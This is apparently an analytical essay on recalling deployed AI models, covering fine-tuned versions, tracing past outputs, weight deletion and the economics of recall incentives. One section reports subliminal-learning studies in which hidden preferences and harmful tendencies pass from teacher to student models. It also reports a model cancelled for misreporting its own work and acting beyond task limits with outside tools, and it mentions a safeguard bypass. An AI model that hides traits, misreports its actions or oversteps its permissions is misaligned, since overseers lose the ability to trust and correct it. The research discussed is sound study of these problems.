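W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a table of the base model's weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables learned from the customer's data. r sets the size of B and A, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. B and A are useless without W₀, and adding them to another model's weights would change that model arbitrarily.

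A developer can also fine-tune all the weights. The result can run by itself, but it is essentially a modified copy of the recalled model, so the developer can't safely give it to the customer. With either method, the fine-tuned model may have the base model's defect, so a recall has to include the fine-tuned versions.

Since customers can't take the fine-tuned model, they need everything required to train another one. They should be able to download their training examples, the test questions they held back, their training settings, their standing instructions to the model, and any files and conversations stored with the developer. The download has to work while the model is off. In Kim's study, 45 percent of late migrations came more than three months after the shutdown, so keeping the material for a year is safer than for 90 days.

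The developer should also store the small tables of corrections until it decides whether to bring the model back. If it redeploys the original weights behind a new filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, customers' fine-tuned versions can work again. If it retrains the weights, customers will probably have to repeat their fine-tuning.

A recall can also disable search tools that use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a search tool finds relevant documents by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the user's question. Each model assigns the numbers differently, so embeddings from different models can't be compared. If a recall removes the model that made the embeddings, the tool can't process new questions, and the customer must recompute the embeddings for the whole collection with another model. Many companies use a separate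 model for embeddings, so recalling a chat model would not affect them.

Recomputing embeddings is usually cheap if the customer has kept the original text. Suppose a company has 10 million documents averaging 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing all 5 billion tokens would cost $500. If the company kept only the embeddings, it would have to find the documents again.

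### Finding the decisions a recalled model influenced

Switching off a model doesn't correct its earlier outputs. A hospital may have copied a faulty summary into a patient's record, or a bank may have refused a loan because of a wrong risk score. To find these cases, customers need a record of which model version produced each output, similar to the lot number on a medicine.

The exact model version and the time of each answer can serve this purpose if the customer saves them with the output. Suppose a hospital has 40,000 AI-written summaries, and the developer reports that one version omitted allergies between March 3 and April 14. If 5,000 summaries have that version and those dates, the hospital can check only those, starting with patients who are still in treatment. Without these details, it would have to check all 40,000 or guess, as valsartan users without lot numbers had to.

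The time of an output is not enough to identify which version of a model produced it, because developers often release updates gradually. During the two days in April 2025 when OpenAI rolled out its flattering version of GPT-4o, two people using ChatGPT at the same moment could have been talking to different versions. The version name may not be enough either, since OpenAI first responded to the problem by changing the model's standing instructions without changing its weights. Customers should save the name of the model that answered, not the alias they requested, and developers should publish dated lists of changes to instructions and filters.

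*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a procedure for withdrawing AI systems. After formally deciding on the withdrawal, the organization would first preserve evidence by archiving the outputs, the decisions that followed, the warnings it received and a copy of the data at the time. Later steps include checking whether wrong classifications remain in its records and giving people a way to challenge past decisions.

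Frimpong describes six kinds of "debris" that a withdrawn system can leave behind:

1. Legitimacy: the public still distrusts the institution.
2. Accountability: nobody is responsible for repairing the damage.
3. Capability: staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves.
4. Data: the system's wrong classifications are still in the records.
5. Procedure: people still follow routines designed around the system.
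6. Equity: people whom the system harmed have had no remedy.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. The best-documented case is from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the system had been withdrawn. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

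The Dutch case provides good evidence of lost trust, unfinished repairs and victims without a remedy. Much of the harm happened while the system was running, and both officials and software caused it. But ending the system did not give families their money back. Frimpong also cites more than 1,600 cases in which authorities removed children from affected families, and attributes the removals to the financial and administrative fallout. The number alone doesn't show how many of those children would have been removed anyway.

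For the other three kinds of debris, Frimpong relies mostly on inference. For example, between 2014 and 2017 Amazon built an experimental hiring tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations, so they may have kept some of its biases after the company abandoned it. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has published evidence that they did. Checking records for old classifications after a recall is still worthwhile, because a wrong risk score in a database can affect the next decision even if nobody has lost a skill.

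### Models trained on the recalled model's answers

Developers often train one model on another's answers because it is cheaper than having people write examples. If the recalled model flattered its users, a model that learned from its conversations may do the same. Research since 2025 suggests that removing the flattering answers from the training data may not be enough to prevent this.

That year Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers were left, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on those numbers. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often than it had before the training. They also found that a tendency toward harmful behavior could pass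 from teacher to student.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and got the same general result. They also tried other preferences. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen model mentioned him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent after training on ordinary numbers. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a model from the French company Mistral, and some animals became less popular after the training.

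Other experiments have found the effect in more realistic data. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found that a preference passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted it. A preference for dolphins increased by about 19 percentage points with unrelated text and 18 with contradictory text.

A trait can also survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models, each on numbers generated by the previous model. Every answer from the first teachers mentioned owls. The share fell to 55.6 percent in the first students and 21.1 percent after ten rounds, while the untrained model never mentioned owls. The researchers chose the first teachers in two of the three chains because most of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

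When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default instructions, the tenth-round student models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference for owls. A developer that tests a descendant of a recalled model under only one set of instructions could therefore miss an inherited defect.

The main objection comes from Nief and colleagues, who found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small correction. It also weakened or vanished when the instructions during testing differed from those during training, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1. They consider it a fragile product of one training method. Their results make it less likely that a recalled model's hidden traits have spread widely. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose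 how that service trains models. Many businesses also train only a small correction because it is cheap.

A developer should keep a record of which models it trained on which outputs and, after a recall, test every descendant for the defect under several sets of instructions. It should start with models that share the recalled model's base, since most of the evidence for hidden transfer involves such pairs. It should also warn outside companies that trained on the outputs. If a descendant has the defect, its developer should retrain it without the suspect data or recall it. A descendant that passes can stay in use, because the evidence is too mixed to justify recalling a whole family of models as a precaution.

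Testing works only if the developer knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find unknown traits. The method compares how several datasets from one teacher, each teaching a different skill, change a student's weights. A change common to all of them may reflect a hidden trait. Developers could not yet rely on such a method to rule out hidden traits in a descendant. The paper also demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks.

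None of this applies if the defect was in a filter outside the model. Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a model trained on Fable's answers would not inherit those filters or their gaps.

### Should the developer delete the weights?

After a recall, the developer can delete the weights, keep them in secure storage, or let a small group of researchers study them. Deletion gives the best protection against theft. A stolen copy is easy to carry, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

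But deletion also makes it impossible to reproduce the failure, check whether a fix works or bring the model back. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran into a similar problem when studying subliminal learning. They could not rerun Cloud and colleagues' original GPT-4.1 experiments because the fine-tuning service was gone. They had to use other models, so they can't tell whether some differences in their results come from the models or from the effect itself.

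Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. One reason was to keep past models available for research. The constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026, allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. The promise doesn't cover customer access to the old models.

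US regulators have sometimes required the opposite. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed using photos from users it had misled. In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Deletion kept both companies from profiting from data they had obtained or used improperly. That reason doesn't apply to a lawfully trained model that turns out to be dangerous.

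The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a safety recall. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the settlement required the company to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. Before ordering a company to delete a large AI model, a regulator should make sure investigators have finished with the weights or have a sealed copy, since deleting them could destroy evidence for the people the model harmed.

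For most recalled models, the best choice is to store the weights securely. The developer should remove them from every computer that serves customers, get written confirmation that its cloud partners have done the same, and keep an encrypted copy offline that no employee can open alone. Outside researchers could apply to run specific tests on an isolated computer, under supervision and without being able to copy the weights. They should get access only when a less dangerous model can't answer their question, because each use takes the weights out of storage.

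Deletion makes sense for a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people, if no reliable fix exists and the developer can't protect the weights from a well-funded thief. Deletion does little good if the developer's newer models have the same dangerous ability. For instance, deleting Fable 5 in November 2026 would have protected hardly anyone, because Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.2.

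## Do recall costs discourage developers from pulling risky models?

Recall costs probably discourage developers from pulling risky models, because a developer pays for much of a recall while other people would suffer most of the harm it prevents. Economists have studied this problem for decades in cars, drugs and household goods. There is much less evidence on AI companies, because they have rarely had to withdraw a model that many businesses relied on.

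Suppose a model is expected to do $100 million of harm if it stays online. The developer would bear only $10 million of that through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, partly because victims of a cyberattack, for instance, may never learn which model the attackers used. A recall would prevent all the harm, but would cost the developer $50 million and its customers $20 million.

The recall avoids $100 million of harm at a total cost of $70 million, so society gains $30 million. The developer spends $50 million to avoid $10 million in losses, which leaves it $40 million worse off. If it considers only its own finances, it will leave the model running.

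The developer gains from a recall only if

sH > C

where s is its share of the harm, H is the expected harm and C is its own cost of carrying out the recall. With H at $100 million and C at $50 million, it will act only if it bears more than 50 percent of the harm. If the law also makes it compensate customers for their $20 million, C rises to $70 million and the developer must bear more than 70 percent. With its actual share of 10 percent, it would not act until the expected harm passed $500 million, or $700 million with compensation.

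Compensating customers helps when the developer bears nearly all the harm. A developer that bore 100 percent of the harm and owed its customers nothing would recall the model whenever the expected harm exceeded $50 million. Recalling it to avoid $60 million in expected harm would be a mistake, because the recall costs $70 million in all. Requiring the developer to compensate its customers would prevent such recalls. But a developer that bears less than about 71 percent of the harm already recalls too seldom, and compensation would make it recall even less often.

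### When do companies recall products voluntarily?

In 2000, two customers of the retailer Williams-Sonoma reported that they could not turn off the gas on a small propane grill. Nobody had been hurt, but the company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers, offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, notes that the company won public praise. Welling (1990), in *A Theory of Voluntary Recalls and Product Liability*, offers an explanation for such recalls. A company that expects to stay in business can gain from a reputation for honesty, so admitting a defect may raise its later sales. The grill recall also cost only about $250,000 in refunds and certificates.

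In Spier's model, reputation plays no part and the law makes a manufacturer pay for every injury. The company learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it, and can then offer to buy it back. It offers too little because no one else is bidding. If each unit will do $100 of expected harm and the company offers $60, a customer who values the product at $80 keeps it. The company also ignores the benefit to customers who value the product at less than $60 and sell it back, so it starts too few recalls even though it pays for every injury.

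Spier proposes making the company pay only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost, so a company can avoid liability by giving the warning in time. But a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much customers valued it and what it would have cost to reach them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions."

A developer doesn't need to buy back a hosted model, so the problem of low buyback offers doesn't arise. But in Spier's analysis, the customers are also the people who get hurt, and after a warning they can decide whether to keep using the product. If criminals are using an AI model to attack other people, warning its users doesn't protect the victims. For AI, the duty would have to be to restrict or withdraw the model.

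Another question is whether a recall should end the company's liability to customers who ignore it. Hua (2011) finds in *Product Recall and Liability* that if a recall makes no difference to liability, companies may recall too seldom. If a recall ends liability, more customers return the product, which makes the recall more expensive, so companies won't necessarily recall more often. This question matters mostly for open-weight models, because people can keep running their copies after the developer asks them to stop.

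A regulator can intervene where courts make companies pay too little. In Marino's *A Model of Product Recalls with Asymmetric Information* (1997), the threat of an ordered recall gives manufacturers a reason to design safer products. The European Commission's recall power could have the same effect on AI developers if its small staff can find the defects.

### Vioxx and the fear of lawsuits

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Over the next couple of years, studies tentatively suggested that it increased the risk of heart disease. Merck changed the label but kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a new study confirmed the danger. Patients soon filed thousands of lawsuits. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that the prospect of such lawsuits can delay a recall.

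A drug recall alerts patients and their lawyers that the drug may have caused an injury. A patient who has a heart attack, for example, may not otherwise suspect a drug, because heart attacks are common. A recall also looks like an admission of fault, which makes juries more likely to blame the manufacturer for injuries that happened before it. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it in 2001, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the withdrawal, patients had filed close to 15,000 lawsuits.

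An example shows how this can discourage a recall. Suppose a drug is certainly defective. Heart attacks among past users have caused $200 million in harm, and heart attacks among future users will cause another $100 million if sales continue. The drug is responsible for 80 percent of this harm, and the rest would have happened anyway.

- If the company keeps selling, courts make it pay for the 80 percent, which is $240 million of the $300 million total.
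- If it recalls the drug, all the past victims sue and win, and it pays $200 million.

The recall prevents $80 million of harm but reduces what the company owes by only $40 million, so the company will keep selling if the remaining sales are worth more than that. If heart attacks had already caused past users $400 million of harm, the company would owe $400 million with or without a recall, and the recall would save it nothing. A recall therefore gets harder for the company to justify the longer a product has been on sale. For an AI model, the growing number of customers who depend on it makes a recall harder still.

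The same calculation discourages companies from looking for defects. Suppose the company with $200 million of past harm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its drug is defective, and further sales are worth $30 million. If a conclusive study found the defect, a recall would prevent $80 million of harm and lose $30 million in sales, a gain to society of $50 million. A 20 percent chance of that gain makes the study worth $10 million to society. The recall would save the company $40 million in liability and lose it $30 million in sales, so the study is worth only $2 million to the company. If the study cost $5 million, the company would refuse to pay for it, even though it is worth more than that to society. A developer deciding whether to search a year of usage logs for signs of a dangerous flaw is in a similar position.

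Ben-Shahar's assumption that every past victim wins after a recall is extreme. The history of Vioxx also fits a simpler explanation, that Merck did not find the early studies convincing. The problem disappears if victims and courts already know as much about the defect as the company does, because then a recall gives them no new reason to sue. That is far from true of AI models. Customers can't inspect the weights or other customers' conversations, and someone whose bank account a hacker emptied has no way to find out which model wrote the code.

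### Why General Motors waited ten years

General Motors knew as early as 2004 that some of its cars had a faulty ignition switch, which could shut off the engine while the car was moving and keep the airbags from inflating. It recalled 2.6 million of them in 2014. By August 2015, the switch had been linked to 124 deaths. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) reports that GM set aside $625 million for damages and agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal charge of hiding the defect. NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but saw no clear trend in the complaints. Its defects office had 57 employees to handle about 35,000 complaints a year.

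Cho and colleagues built a mathematical model of a company that suspects a defect and has to decide whether to tell the regulator. They compared the American policy, under which NHTSA announces every investigation it opens, with the British one, under which the regulator says nothing until it has confirmed a defect. Under either policy, the company has a reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm, because it has a good chance of getting away with it. Under the American policy, it also has a reason to hide a defect that could do serious harm but may not exist, because the announcement alone would drive buyers away.

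The researchers point out that the recent big cover-ups came to light in the United States, not in Britain. This only weakly supports their model, since American prosecutors may have looked harder. But the model does describe the position of an AI developer that has an unconfirmed report of a dangerous flaw.

Earlier studies that Cho and colleagues review suggest that an AI recall may be especially slow. Hora and others found in 2011 that companies take longer to recall a product when nobody has been hurt yet, and when the fault is in its design rather than its manufacturing. Both would often be true of a dangerous model. Colak and Bray found in 2019 that car makers start recalls mainly to avoid customer complaints, not to avoid government orders. The victims of a hacker who uses a model are not the developer's customers, so harm to them would not lead to customer complaints.

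Cost seems to affect which recalls companies start themselves. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied the six largest car makers from 1980 to 1998. The manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls, and the government was more likely to start large ones. But the manufacturers' recalls tended to involve more hazardous defects than the government's.

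### How investors react

Executives may also worry about the share price. In 1985 Jarrell and Peltzman reported that after car and drug recalls, companies lost far more in market value than the recalls cost them directly. Their rivals' shares fell too, which suggests that buyers had lost confidence in the whole industry. Hoffer and others disputed these results in 1988 after reanalyzing the car data, and Cho and colleagues still describe the effect of car recalls on share prices as unclear.

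Two later studies found that when a company recalls a product, its share price falls and its competitors' share prices rise. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014 and found significant falls when the recalls were announced, along with short-term gains for rivals. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) found that competitors also gained from the recall of Firestone tires on the Ford Explorer, and that investors overreacted at first, then corrected themselves as the actual costs became known. If AI investors behave this way, a developer that recalls a model can expect to lose market value relative to its competitors.

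Being the first to recall seems especially expensive. *Hiding in the Herd* analyzed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 percent came in clusters. The average cluster lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The company that went first lost up to 67 percent more market value than those that followed. Some clusters may have formed because several car makers used the same faulty part, but the difference in losses still gives every company a reason to wait for another to go first. AI developers could easily end up in the same position, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

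There is some evidence that companies do best in the long run when they start a recall themselves. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017) found this pattern in share values after 280 car recalls, in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*. Part of the reason may be that companies tend to start the cheap recalls themselves, as Rupp and Taylor found.

### What AI companies have done so far

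Microsoft and Meta lost little beyond some embarrassment when they pulled Tay and Galactica, because no other business depended on either model. The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 affected far more people, but OpenAI had an earlier version ready. These cases show that developers will withdraw a bad model when they lose little by doing so.

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was less lazy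 than its predecessor, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task.

By canceling the release, OpenAI gave up a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But no customer had built anything on it. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before.

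Suppose canceling the launch in the opening example would have cost the developer $5 million. Because it bears 10 percent of the harm, it would have spent $5 million to avoid $10 million and canceled the launch. A month after launch, the same developer with the same concern for safety would have to spend $50 million on a recall, so it would leave the model running. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but weak evidence that OpenAI would recall a model its customers relied on. One benefit of expensive recalls is that they give developers a strong reason to test carefully before launch. Similarly, in Spier's model, companies put less effort into safe design if they can fix problems later with a recall.

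Other evidence suggests that developers are reluctant to withdraw a model in use. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers after users protested, though it had retired the model for reasons other than safety. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline only under a government order, and objected that the flaw was minor. A developer worried about costs would act this way, but so would one that was right about the flaw.

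O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pulls a model for safety may fall behind competitors that care less about it. They also list legal and reputational risks among the reasons a company might hesitate. The danger from competitors may be smaller than developers fear, since only 8 percent of the migrations in Kim's study that named a new model were to a different provider. But a recall that left customers with no safe successor would probably send many more to a competitor.

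### How firm are developers' promises?

A developer could reduce the temptation to delay by promising in advance when it will withdraw a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A policy combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54 percent.

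Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not specify who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. A customer or regulator reading such a policy could not predict when the company would withdraw a model. But the scores measure only what companies promise in these documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Low scores are also unsurprising in such a young industry.

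Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more specific than most. If a model turned out to have certain dangerous capabilities and Anthropic could not protect it adequately, even with temporary measures, the company would replace it with a less capable one. But Anthropic itself would judge whether the protection was adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk against their competitors in this way, which could let standards fall across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened their promises without a clear explanation.

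California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published policy. This makes the promises in these policies more meaningful, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because a promise only to "consider" a recall is hard to break.

### Can recalls come too easily?

A recall can be right even if it later looks like a false alarm. The $100 million of expected harm in the opening example could be a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster. Nine times out of ten, the disaster would not have happened anyway, and customers would be angry at having lost the model for nothing. The recall would still be worth its $70 million cost as long as the chance of disaster was above 7 percent. At 2 percent, the recall would cost society $50 million more than the harm it was expected to prevent.

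Frequent recalls on weak evidence would also discourage releases. Suppose a developer expects to earn $8 million from a useful, safe model, but sees a one-in-five chance that officials will force a mistaken recall costing it $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so it will not release the model. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5. But the company kept releasing new models after the June order, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2. One episode may not change a developer's plans, especially if it expects the next dispute to go better.

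The effect on disclosure may be more serious. Amazon's report led to Fable 5 going offline worldwide, so a researcher who finds a similar bypass may hesitate to report it, and a developer may prefer not to know. The share-price studies suggest that competitors gain customers when a model is withdrawn, which would give them a reason to exaggerate its flaws to officials. Both problems are good reasons to have someone independent reproduce a reported flaw before a recall, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

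Car recalls have drawn similar criticism. In 2009 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article complaining that NHTSA had calculated what its safety standards added to the price of a car but had no such estimate for recalls. Regulators of AI models could avoid this criticism by asking customers what each recall cost them.

### Which remedies would help?

The table applies several remedies to the opening example, one at a time. The amounts are invented, like the rest of the example.

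| Change | Developer's result if it recalls the model |
|---|---|
| None | Loses $40 million |
| It must compensate customers in full | Loses $60 million |
| Contracts excuse it from $15 million of penalties for missed service | Loses $25 million |
| Insurance pays $43 million of its recall costs | Gains $3 million |
| It expects a $45 million penalty for not recalling | Gains $5 million |
| Its share of the harm rises to 60 percent | Gains $10 million |

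**Liability** is the most direct remedy because it makes the developer bear more of the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. But businesses cannot claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses. If the directive covered only $30 million of the $100 million of harm, paying those claims in full would still leave the developer's share below 50 percent.

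The directive could also create the problem Ben-Shahar describes, since it tells courts to consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. Its preamble says that a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect, which should help. American evidence rules go further and generally bar using a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective. Such a rule can protect a company in front of a jury, but people who might sue can still hear about the recall.

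American courts are unlikely to order developers to recall models. Bexis (2024), writing on a law blog, quotes rulings from Kentucky and Kansas that leave recall decisions to government agencies. Such agencies exist for cars and drugs, but no US agency has a specific power to recall an AI model. Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $5 billion cannot pay more than 5 percent of the damages from a $100 billion disaster.

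**Penalties for delay** need to be large because a company that waits may not be caught. In the example, the expected penalty must exceed $40 million to deter the developer from waiting. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the fine must exceed $160 million. GM's $900 million settlement was large enough, but California's $1 million maximum is not. Penalties must also be predictable. *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, a critical article by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, reports that NHTSA's only fine in 2018 was $20,000, for a dealer that had sold unrepaired recalled cars, and that enforcement seemed to depend on which party was in power.

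A large fine for delay can also discourage a company that has already waited six months from announcing a recall, because the announcement would reveal the delay. The penalty should therefore grow with each day of delay and be much lower for a company that comes forward before anyone else finds the problem.

Insurance can encourage or discourage a recall, depending on what it covers. A policy that pays for the recall itself makes the developer more willing to act. In the example, a payment of $43 million leaves the developer with $7 million of costs. Because it bears 10 percent of the harm, it would then recall the model whenever the expected harm exceeded $70 million, which is exactly when a recall benefits society. But the developer might also be less careful before release. A policy that pays victims makes the developer less willing to recall the model, unless the insurer can insist on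 it, because the developer bears less of the harm.

Insurance may have to be compulsory for small companies. Echazu and Frascatore (2012), in *Supply Chain Quality, Mandatory Insurance, and Recall Risk*, studied manufacturers that have to recall a product because a supplier cut corners. A contract can make the supplier pay, but it won't deter the supplier if the manufacturer can't collect. A hospital software company that builds on a start-up's model has the same problem.

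**Contract exemptions** from service guarantees cost the public nothing and could be in place before the next recall, but customers would bear the losses. The exemptions should not cover harm caused by the model. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, find that under some conditions a company will use its contracts to reject liability for accidents and then invest too little in safety.

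**Protected disclosure** would let a developer report a suspected flaw to a regulator without immediately alarming customers or giving plaintiffs an admission of fault. Cho and colleagues suggest keeping an investigation confidential if the suspected defect could do serious harm, or announcing it only once a preliminary check has found something. They also recommend faster investigations to shorten buyers' uncertainty. For an AI model, the preliminary check might mean reproducing a jailbreak, which could take days instead of months. Customers would keep using a possibly dangerous model during that time, so the confidential period should be short and end at once if there are signs of actual harm. The same protection should cover outside researchers and employees who report a flaw.

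**Common triggers** for recalls are the best answer to developers' fear of going first. If every developer had agreed to withdraw any model that reached a certain level of danger, the first to do so would look more unlucky than reckless, and a competitor whose model had the same flaw would have to withdraw it too. Developers have shown some interest in acting together. Perez describes a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for outside evaluators inside the companies and shared checkpoints on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. But the proposal concerns how fast companies develop new models and does not settle how they would stop one already in use.

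A common trigger would also make Spier's rule easier to apply. A court could ask whether the model had reached the agreed level and how quickly the developer responded, instead of estimating what a recall would have cost and what harm it would have prevented. Anthropic's jailbreak scale would not be enough, though, because it measures only the danger a model adds beyond that of models already on sale, and the trigger has to measure the model's total danger.
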